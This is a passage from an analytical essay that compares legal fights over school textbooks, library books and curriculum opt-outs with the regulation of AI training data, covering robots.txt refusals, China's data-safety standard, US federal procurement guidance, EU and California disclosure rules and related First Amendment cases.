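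The Supreme Court applied this test in Ienaga's third lawsuit. In 1983 the ministry had told him to delete a passage on Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that experimented on prisoners in China, saying there was no reliable research on it yet. The court looked at what scholars had published by then and ruled, by 3 votes to 2, that the ministry was plainly wrong. Over the course of the lawsuit, judges found four of the ministry's demands unlawful, including two about the Nanjing massacre, and upheld several others. They ordered the government to pay Ienaga ¥400,000, about $3,400 at the time.

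The judges only had to check a factual claim that officials had used to justify a deletion, not decide how a textbook should describe Unit 731. American courts have no comparable test under the Free Speech Clause. If they had one, a judge could ask whether the Texas board had a sound basis for its 2026 standard on early Islam, which several of its own advisers had warned against.

However, the test gives officials a lot of leeway and helps little where historians disagree. The litigation was also slow. Ienaga was in his fifties when he first sued and 83 when he finished, and by then the pupils who had used the edited textbook of the early 1980s were adults.

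### What judges can find out

Suppose a school board removes a book on the history of racism from its libraries. The board says the book is too difficult for the pupils, but emails show that most members thought it was unpatriotic. The table shows how the main tests apply to this removal.

| Test | Question for the judge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Edwards*: religious purpose | Did the board act to promote a religion? | The removal stands |
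| *Hazelwood*: educational purpose | Is the book's difficulty a reasonable ground? | The removal probably stands |
| Brennan's opinion in *Pico*: motive | Was dislike of the book's ideas the decisive reason? | The removal probably fails |
| *Llano*: no right to receive | None | The removal stands |
| *Ienaga*: abuse of discretion | Did the board badly misjudge the book or the scholarship? | It depends on how difficult the book really is |

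Courts are best at establishing what happened. They can make people hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which an election or a public hearing can't do. That is how outsiders learned about the drafts of *Of Pandas and People*. In the Llano case, testimony showed that the director had not read the books she removed.

Judges are also good at checking whether officials followed their own procedure. In *Campbell v. St. Tammany Parish School Board* (1995), which the *Llano* ruling later overturned, the Fifth Circuit considered a Louisiana school board's removal of a book on voodoo from its libraries. The court noted that many board members hadn't read the whole book, and that the board had ignored two committees that wanted to keep it for older pupils with parental permission. The judges could see that the process was flawed without deciding whether the book was suitable for children.

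Courts are much worse at choosing content themselves than at reviewing how officials chose it. In the first *Llano* appeal, two judges who accepted the same rule disagreed about 9 of the 17 books. In *Virgil*, the judges upheld a decision they thought was foolish. Courts therefore have good reason to avoid choosing content, but not to ignore how officials chose it. For that reason, the dissenters' approach in *Llano* seems better than the majority's, at least for public libraries.

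Lawsuits also work better against removals than against a librarian's quiet decision not to order a book, because removals usually have a known date and often follow an email or a vote. Most web pages missing from a corpus are like the book that nobody ordered. But adding a word to a blocklist or raising a quality threshold is a specific change made at a specific time, and a court could ask who made it and why if the developer had kept a record.

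## Letting objectors opt out instead of changing the content

Most people who sued over textbooks and library books wanted to change what everyone could read. An opt-out leaves the content in place and excuses only the person who objects. American courts refused religious parents an opt-out in the 1980s but granted one in 2025. Opt-outs also exist for training data, but they usually let an author or website withdraw content rather than let the learner avoid it.

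### The Hawkins County reading books

In 1983 Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a new reading series for grades 1 to 8. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade book. She then spent more than 200 hours on the series and sorted her objections into 17 categories, including evolution, magic and pacifism. The middle school principal let pupils whose parents objected leave the room and work from an older textbook. That November the school board voted unanimously to end all such arrangements.

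Seven families sued, and a trial judge ordered the schools to excuse their children, but the Sixth Circuit reversed him in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987). Chief Judge Lively held that reading about an idea doesn't burden a pupil's religion unless the school also makes the pupil affirm or deny a belief, or do something the religion forbids. He also doubted that any accommodation would satisfy the parents, because one of them, Frost, had testified that schools could not present some subjects without offending her beliefs.

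Judge Boggs agreed only with the result. He wrote that the parents had asked only for an opt-out, and that the board had no evidence of harm from the original arrangement. Judge Kennedy expected harm if the arrangement continued, because teachers used the stories in other lessons, so a science teacher would have to know what offended each family and send children out when that material came up. The arrangement had lasted less than a term, so it's hard to say which judge was right.

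After the board's vote, most of the children moved to home schooling, religious schools or public schools outside the county. One boy came back because his family couldn't afford anything else.

### The Montgomery County storybooks

Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons in the 2022–23 school year. In one, *Prince & Knight*, the prince marries the knight. The school board at first told parents when teachers would use the books and let them excuse their children. It ended the opt-outs within a year, saying that the growing number of requests would disrupt classes. Parents of several faiths sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025).

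In his majority opinion, Justice Samuel Alito asks whether the teaching would substantially interfere with a child's religious development, or pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to pass on. He says judges should consider the family's beliefs, the child's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses pupils to conform. In this case, the board had suggested that if a child said someone born a girl can't be a boy, the teacher should call the comment hurtful.

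Once parents show such a burden, the school must prove that refusing opt-outs is necessary to serve an interest of the highest order. The board argued that it needed to avoid disruption, but it already excused pupils from its unit on sexuality. Alito also rejected the argument that unhappy parents could choose a private school, because many can't afford one and Maryland law requires them to send their children to school somewhere. The court ordered the board to give the parents notice and excuse their children while the case continued.

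Alito refused to treat the distinction between exposure and compulsion as decisive, which removes the basis of Lively's opinion. Frost might still lose today, since she objected to themes that ran through eight years of reading lessons. Alito suggested that parents who want to withdraw children from all schooling have more to prove than parents who object to part of a curriculum, and Frost's claim falls between the two. The ruling also gives little help to parents with secular objections because, as Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor’s Unanswered Questions* (2026) notes, the court based the right on the constitutional protection of religious exercise.

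Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that schools couldn't predict what would offend members of more than 370 religious groups. She said districts that couldn't afford lawsuits or parallel lessons might drop any content likely to draw objections, so a few parents' opt-outs would change what every child studied. She expected books about LGBTQ people to go first, and thought evolution and the history of vaccines could follow.

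### What has happened since

The Banner, a Maryland news organisation, obtained the county's opt-out forms for the first four months of the next school year. Only 56 families had used them, in a district of more than 156,000 pupils. Some parents at different schools submitted matching lists of titles, as people also do when they challenge library books. The requests covered many books besides the disputed storybooks, including a collection of Anne Frank's tales, a picture book about a hijab and a book of Greek myths.

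This is good evidence against the flood of requests that the board feared, at least in one county. It is much weaker evidence against Sotomayor's warning. A school has to notify parents about a disputed book even if only one family objects, and the easiest way to avoid notifying them is to stop using the book. If teachers did that, they would also receive fewer requests.

Silver, Polikoff and Saavedra (2025), in *Most Americans support parental opt-out of school curriculum*, also predicted that districts might drop such books, but they gave no examples. The Montgomery schools had withdrawn two of the disputed books before the ruling (Walsh, 2025, *Supreme Court Sides With Parents in LGBTQ+ Curriculum Opt-Out Case*), so the ruling can't explain their withdrawal. Democracy Forward's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* stresses that the decision doesn't require any school to remove a book.

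Districts may be cautious anyway. The county settled the case in February 2026 for $1.5 million and promised notice, alternative lessons and opt-outs, according to Maryland Matters' *Montgomery County schools, parents reach settlement in suit over LGBTQ+ books* (2026). Becket, the law firm that represented the parents, said the payment put schools nationwide "on notice". A district that drops a storybook risks no comparable payment, and the same kind of imbalance leads librarians to reject lawful books. However, Christianity Daily's *California Parents Sue School District Over LGBT Lessons After Supreme Court Ruling* describes a June 2026 lawsuit alleging that schools in Sunnyvale still refused opt-outs.

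Voters seem to prefer opt-outs to removals. Researchers at Florida State University (2025) found broad support for excusing children on religious grounds, but much less for taking LGBTQ-themed books out of schools. Support for opt-outs may be shallow. When Silver and colleagues showed half of their respondents a short paragraph on the drawbacks of opt-outs, 41% favoured granting a parent's opt-out request, compared with 57% of the others. But the paragraph gave only one side of the argument, and one in favour of opt-outs might have raised support.

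### Withdrawing text from a corpus

Authors and websites that opt out of training object to the use of their own work. They are more like a novelist who refuses to let a school use her book than a parent who keeps a child out of a lesson.

Most websites that opt out do so through their robots.txt file, which lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. Only the site's owner can edit the file, so a novelist can't use it to protect chapters somebody else has posted. The owner must also know each crawler's name, and a company that ignores the file can still copy the pages.

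A robots.txt file also can't remove pages that have already been archived. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the websites behind CommonPool, a set of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler. That crawler obeys robots.txt, so the researchers suspect that many owners refused only after it had archived their pages. Developers can choose to honour late refusals. For its Apertus models, the Swiss AI Initiative removed pages from older snapshots if the sites had since opted out.

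European copyright law makes some opt-outs legally binding. A 2019 directive allows companies to copy text they can lawfully access to analyse it by computer, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. A rights holder who does nothing has therefore, in effect, agreed. For text on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Rights holders can't opt out of copying by research organisations for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

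Refusals rose quickly once people knew what crawlers were collecting text for. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in less than a year, robots.txt files came to restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4 and other major corpora, and over 28% of those from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Nearly 45% of tokens came from sites whose terms of service imposed some restriction. How much text people have withdrawn therefore depends heavily on whether terms of service count as a refusal when crawlers don't read them.

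Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers for new customers unless they choose to allow them. It said more than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them. Defaults like this could also exclude pages whose owners have no objection. For example, a health clinic that wants teenagers to find its advice on contraception might be left out of future corpora because nobody on its staff changed the setting.

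### What remains after people withdraw

Longpre and colleagues expect withdrawals to leave corpora with less news and forum discussion and a larger share of old text. The effect on a model may be small at first. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving out that text hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major biomedical publishers made them worse at biomedicine.

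Sources that want to influence models have no reason to withdraw, so their share of the data grows when others do. If they supply a share *s* of the documents on a subject and everyone else withdraws a fraction *w* of theirs, that share rises to *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*)). Waight and colleagues found that up to 24% of the Chinese documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions matched state-coordinated media. If half of the other documents were withdrawn, a 24% share would rise to 39%.

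A developer can also reverse the default and use only text whose owners have given permission in advance. The Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, takes this approach. Its developers used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computing power. The Llama models were already old in 2025, so the result doesn't show that open text is enough to train a leading model.

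Open licences are also an imperfect measure of consent, because many people who put their work under one did so years before they had heard of language models. Even if every author consented, relying on openly licensed work would skew the corpus, because governments, scientists and programmers use open licences much more than novelists and newspapers do.

### Why a user can't skip part of the training

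A pupil can leave the room during one story because the class reads it at a particular time. A model's users cannot opt out this way, because every training document slightly changes the parameters that all users share. To excuse one user from a body of text, the developer would have to train a second model without it, which is expensive even for a small model.

FlexOlmo (2025), an experimental model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a partial exception. Its developers trained separate modules on different collections of data and can switch one off without retraining the rest. This could work for a newspaper's archive, but somebody has to separate the archive from the other data before training, and all users still share the underlying model.

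Users who dislike a model's training data can partly make up for it by pasting in a missing article or telling the model to answer from another point of view. This helps less with a slant they haven't noticed. For example, someone who asks about China only in Chinese may never learn that the same model answers differently in English.

People who object to a model's pretraining data can also use a different model. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying to complain, and warned that the people who care most about quality may leave first and so stop pressing for change. In Hawkins County, most of the children whose parents objected to the textbooks left the county's schools, which kept using the books.

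Leaving is a remedy only if the alternative is different. Many developers start from Common Crawl, so a user who switches assistants may get a model trained on much the same text with different post-training, and the companies' disclosures are too vague to check whether this is so. A model trained only on licensed text does differ in content, but if it works much worse, objectors are in a position similar to that of the Hawkins County family who couldn't afford private school.

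Alito's argument about private schools only partly applies to chatbots, because no general law requires adults to use one. It becomes much stronger when a school assigns the same assistant to every pupil, or a public agency uses one to decide who gets benefits.

### When leaving settles the dispute

An opt-out works well when the objection concerns only the objector's own child or work. The family that asked Montgomery County to excuse their daughter from Greek myths wanted an equivalent assignment, and her classmates could still read the *Odyssey*. Similarly, a novelist who withdraws one book from a corpus of trillions of tokens has almost no effect on other people.

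Opting out fails when people object to what others will learn. Muslim parents in Texas could probably use *Mahmoud* to excuse their children from the 2026 standard on early Islam. But their children's classmates would still study it, and the parents are worried in large part about what those classmates will think of Muslims. Likewise, people who think a model describes their religion unfairly gain little by not using it if their neighbours and employers do, so they need a way to challenge the content itself.

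Few users will notice if one newspaper leaves a corpus, but losing most newspapers would make the model worse for everyone who asks it about recent events. That doesn't justify denying newspapers the right to refuse, since they don't owe developers free text and developers can offer to pay. But large companies can afford many more licences than small open developers, so widespread refusal could leave users with fewer models to switch to.

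## Government rules on training data: approval, purchasing and disclosure

Governments can change the training data for everyone who uses a model, which no author or user can do by opting out. China limits the text that developers may train on. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys, while the European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data. States similarly reject some textbooks, pay for approved ones and let parents inspect them. But a developer, unlike a textbook board, is separate from the government and has rights against it.

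### China's limit on sources

China's main rule on training data is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2025 by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. It covers both pretraining and post-training data.

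Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a random sample, and may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. After collection, the developer samples each source again and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the text it keeps, using keywords, classifiers or human checks. An appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and sets out how assessors should test the result.

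| Stage | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Random, no minimum size | No more than 5% objectionable |
| After collection | Random, from each source | No more than 5% objectionable |
| After filtering, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| After filtering, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

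A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough for the human check. A corpus with 3% objectionable items would almost always pass, and one with 5% would pass about once in 500 attempts. These odds depend on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so a small team can test a collection too large for anyone to read. The pass mark still allows a lot of objectionable text, since 4% of a billion pages is 40 million.

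A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If 600 of the 10,000 pages on a newspaper's site are objectionable, the developer cannot use the other 9,400 either. But the same pages could apparently enter the corpus as part of a large open dataset, if the dataset as a whole passes and the pages then get through the filter.

The standard defines illegal and unhealthy information by listing 29 risks. Many would be familiar in other countries, such as defamation, breach of privacy and discrimination by sex or age. The first group, however, covers content that violates "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative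 Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. CSET says the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Texas also judges textbooks partly by how they portray the country. But a publisher can sell a rejected textbook to anyone except the state's public schools, while the Chinese standard applies even to services that only adults use. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated media in Chinese text, and removing critics' writing would increase its share.

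The standard discourages excessive caution in a model's answers but not in its training data. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on one test list and no more than 5% of those on another, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. No equivalent test applies to the training data, so a developer can discard lawful text without penalty as long as it has several sources for each language.

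The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory, and the pass marks appear in an appendix headed "for Reference". Meeting them can still become close to a condition of doing business, because services that could influence public opinion must file with the authorities and the standard is meant to support that process. Officials based it on a 2024 document, available as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which instructed companies to carry out a safety assessment and submit the report when they filed.

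It is less clear how strictly officials apply the standard. CSET questions whether they can enforce its more demanding parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Several of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Company engineers can tell officials which rules are workable, but involving them is rather like having textbook publishers help write the rubric that reviewers will use to score their books.

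The companion standard requires a paper trail, a feature familiar to American textbook boards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, developers must attach source information to every data sample and record the web address of pages they collect. A regulator could use these records to trace a page in a corpus back to its origin. The description mentions no public access to the records, so a Chinese version of the health clinic would be no better informed than an American one.

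### What the US government buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It mainly concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, which it blamed for "the suppression or distortion of factual information" in AI, as MeriTalk reported. The order tells federal agencies which language models they may buy, but doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

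The White House budget office issued detailed guidance that December. It requires models to be ideologically neutral and truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes the neutrality requirement as a ban on intentionally encoding political or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

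This rule is mostly about outputs. A model could lean left or right because of the text its developer happened to collect, without the developer intentionally encoding anything. A developer who removed conservative newspapers from a corpus to change the model's answers might well break the rule, but an agency would need to know about the removal. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies may ask vendors about their pretraining and post-training. They must at least request documents such as a model card, a short technical description that includes a summary of the training process. But the guidance tells them not to demand sensitive technical data, and developers tend to regard the details of their corpora as sensitive.

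Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to put the principles into their purchasing procedures. In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued a letter on carrying out the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that agencies can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027.

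Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Texas's textbook adoption process, though it has faults, doesn't let publishers score their own books. The term "neutral" is also vague, and a vendor who wants to keep a large contract has reason to be cautious about anything an official might call ideological.

A large state's textbook list affected pupils elsewhere when separate editions cost too much to be worthwhile, as when a Texas vote affected pupils in Ohio. A developer can cheaply produce a federal edition of an assistant by changing its instructions or its post-training. Elon Musk's xAI already sells a Grok for Government, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. Pretraining a second model for one customer would cost far more, so if agencies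 set conditions on the pretraining data itself, those conditions would probably affect every user of the model. The current guidance gives Washington much less influence than that over what models learn.

### Public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for these summaries in July 2025. Providers use it to name their main public datasets, describe licensed and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template doesn't cover filter thresholds or the weight of each source.

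The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL found that many summaries were vague or missing when that power began.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when they collected it, and whether and why they cleaned it. Developers don't have to list individual works or websites. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and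 has no exemption for small developers.

The California law has no penalty of its own. A legislative committee said it would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Developers have responded to the disclosure requirement with broad descriptions of their data. OpenAI's summary, for example, groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data.

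Parents in an adoption state can open the approved textbook and read the passage that worries them. The European and Californian summaries mainly describe where training data came from, so readers can't use them to check a particular passage.

xAI sued California in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and forces it to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, partly because xAI had relied on what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. Even a decision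 would settle only whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit.

### Why a developer is not a school board

When Texas rejected Daniel Chiras's environmental science textbook, he had no free-speech claim, because the court treated the state's list of approved textbooks as government speech. If Texas banned the sale of any model trained on his book, it would be restricting a private company, which could invoke the First Amendment. Texas could still choose a model for its own classrooms.

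The company would probably rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited the ways large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, also explained why Texas would probably lose over services like Facebook's main feed. She reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles other people's posts into its own product, even if it excludes very little, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinions.

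A developer could argue that it compiles a corpus in the same way. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges a Colorado law that would require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to alter its training data, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department moved to join the case against Colorado, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee.

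*Moody* leaves much unresolved. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to user behavior, and Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded the majority's discussion of Facebook as non-binding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a platform's owners are still expressing themselves if they tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool determines what counts as hateful. A developer does something fairly similar when it uses one model to score web pages for training another, although someone at the company still writes the prompt and picks the cut-off.

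Companies have also found it harder to get a whole law blocked since *Moody*. The Ninth Circuit faulted an earlier order against a California children's privacy law for omitting the analysis that *Moody* requires, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *NetChoice v. AG California* (2025). TikTok, Meta and Google argued that another California law, which limits personalised feeds for children, violated their free-speech rights and those of their users. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block those limits.

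### Whether filtering a corpus is expression

It is hard for a developer to express something through its choice of training data, because a chatbot's users never see the documents it learned from. Facebook's users, by contrast, see the posts it has selected, in the order it has chosen. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that law schools were not expressing a message by denying military recruiters the access they gave other employers. An observer who saw the recruiters working off campus wouldn't know why unless the school explained it. Leaving a web page out of a corpus conveys even less, because users can't see that it is missing.

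Developers also use many filters without meaning to convey a message. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's layout rules because models trained on the remaining text scored better on benchmarks. Developers sued for copyright infringement have described training as extracting statistical patterns from text. That description fits poorly with the claim that choosing the text is like editing an anthology.

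A government can suppress speech by restricting the materials used to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on one newspaper company. A law that barred developers from training models on criticism of the governor would aim to limit what people could later learn from those models, and a judge would be unlikely to accept that it only regulated data processing.

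The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether pretraining curation is protected expression, and the answer may depend on the kind of curation. Removing duplicates looks like manufacturing, but adding thousands of stories about well-behaved AI looks more like editing, because the developer chooses them for their ideas and wants those ideas to affect the model's behavior. The government's reason for acting may matter more than whether curation counts as expression. A ban on text that harms the national image would almost certainly fail in United States courts because it targets a viewpoint, while a requirement to keep records of changes to a filter would have a much better chance of being upheld.

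The government has more freedom as a customer, since it can generally specify what it wants to buy. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government couldn't make groups that received federal AIDS funding adopt its opposition to prostitution as their own policy. By that logic, a condition on how a federal chatbot answers federal employees is probably lawful. A condition on the company's shared pretraining data would be more powerful but also more open to legal challenge, because it would affect all the company's customers.

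The EU's template faces less legal risk than California's law, which must satisfy the First Amendment. EU law also protects freedom of expression, but it allows proportionate limits.

### Forcing companies to publish facts

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that judges use.

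| Test | Usual subject | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual disclosures about products and services | The disclosure is uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

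Most of the argument is over which test applies, because laws seldom survive the first and usually survive the last. *Zauderer* used to cover most factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial subject. Companies have since argued, sometimes successfully, that many other kinds of disclosure are controversial too. Courts have struck down required warnings about cancer risks because scientists disagreed about the risks.

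In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which is particularly relevant to training data, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail, but suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies. The same court also continued to block a requirement that companies report the risks their online services posed to children, because they would have had to give their opinion on what was harmful.

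In xAI's case, Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products. He thought they might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. He rejected xAI's argument that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias, because the remarks xAI relied on came from a supporter's testimony and not from the law or any legislator.

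On appeal, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that they help people work out where a system's biases might come from. That is a sensible reason to want the information, but it may leave xAI's argument about the law's purpose slightly stronger than it was in March. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The brief favours a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

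Legislators who want more disclosure than the current summaries provide would be safest asking for information that already exists. A law could probably require a developer to publish the blocklist it used, its cut-offs and the dates when it changed them, as long as the law protected genuine trade secrets. A law that required an essay on how the developer had dealt with racism in its corpus would be much closer to the one that failed in *X Corp.*, and the essay would be less useful to the clinic than the blocklist.

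### Pressure without a rule

Officials can sometimes get material removed without a law that bans it. In the 1950s, Rhode Island created a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. One distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies to the publishers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship, although it had never formally banned anything.

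The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to suppress speech. The case concerned a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with a gun rights group. Under this rule, a senator can complain that a model is biased but can't threaten the developer with an investigation to make it remove a newspaper from its training data.

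A developer might prefer to comply quietly with an official's request to remove text, and the people whose text it removed would find it very hard to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to take down posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the users lacked standing because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for particular removals. Those users at least knew that the platforms had restricted their posts. If an official persuaded a developer to leave out pages on contraception, a clinic would have to prove that the official was responsible without even being able to find out whether its page was missing.

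## Who has a legitimate claim to choose a training corpus

A developer in the United States probably has a legal right to choose its own training data, but that right doesn't give people who dislike the choice a reason to accept it. Philosophers discuss such reasons as a matter of legitimacy. A parent may think the school board chose a poor biology textbook but still accept that the board was entitled to choose it, because she had a vote and can vote again. A user who thinks a chatbot describes her religion unfairly has no comparable reason to defer to the engineers who chose its training text. She could ask why the engineers should decide rather than voters, scholars, parents or the people the text describes. Philosophers of education have long argued over nearly the same candidates.

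### Amy Gutmann's answer for schools

In *Democratic Education* (1987), one of the most influential modern treatments of who should control education, the political philosopher Amy Gutmann first rejects three simpler answers. Plato would hand education to rulers who know what a good life is. Gutmann replies, in a passage quoted in Hauptli's lecture notes *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education* (2026), that parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on their own values even if the rulers are right. John Locke would leave education to parents, but Gutmann objects that some parents teach contempt for people with whom their children will one day share a government. A third view, which she associates with John Stuart Mill, is that schools should prepare children to choose among as many ways of life as possible without favouring any. Gutmann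 answers that children need some settled character before they can choose sensibly, and that most people want schools to make children good as well as free.

Amy Gutmann's theory divides authority over education among parents, teachers and elected officials. In her view, majorities may decide what schools teach even if they decide badly, because self-government is valuable apart from its results. Her 1993 essay *Democracy & Democratic Education* defines two limits on this power. Nonrepression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life and kinds of society. Nondiscrimination forbids them to deny anyone an educational good for reasons irrelevant to its purpose. In particular, they may not exclude any educable child from the schooling a person needs to take part in democratic politics.

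Both limits follow from the majority's own claim to rule. Voters may choose the curriculum because citizens have a right to shape their society together. Pupils will soon have the same right, so a majority that leaves them unable to question its views denies them the right it relies on.

*Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (Sherry, 1988) reviews the book and summarises how Gutmann applies these principles. A majority may select textbooks and decide whether to require sex education, but it may not arbitrarily ban books from school libraries or make schools teach creationism. Gutmann also thinks teachers should resist majorities that want the curriculum only to repeat their beliefs. Sherry admires the theory but finds little detail on how to carry it out.

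By Gutmann's criterion, the Texas board was entitled to give more time to state history. Its 2026 curriculum standard on early Islam comes closer to repression, even if nobody had taken over the board, because the one-sided description will make it harder for pupils to consider Islam fairly. According to Hauptli's *Supplement for the Fifth Class* (2026), Gutmann would rather reform how boards decide than have somebody overrule them, partly because adults also learn from taking part in a better process.

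### Objections from parents and from neutrality

An essay in Public Discourse, an online journal, argues that parents' authority comes before the state's. Parents have a personal obligation to raise their child, which nobody else can fulfil for them and which requires room to act on their own consciences. They also usually know the child best. The state may help them and set basic requirements, but the essay argues that outsiders should intervene in a family, as in a sovereign country, only in extreme cases such as abuse or neglect.

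Others suspect that "democratic" education favours secular families. In *Civics Lesson*, a pair of reviews by Rogers Smith and Stephen Gilles, Gilles criticises Stephen Macedo's theory, which resembles Gutmann's. He points out that it would let a state require a Jewish day school to teach children about Islamic and Catholic ways of life, even if their parents wanted them to be grounded in their own faith first.

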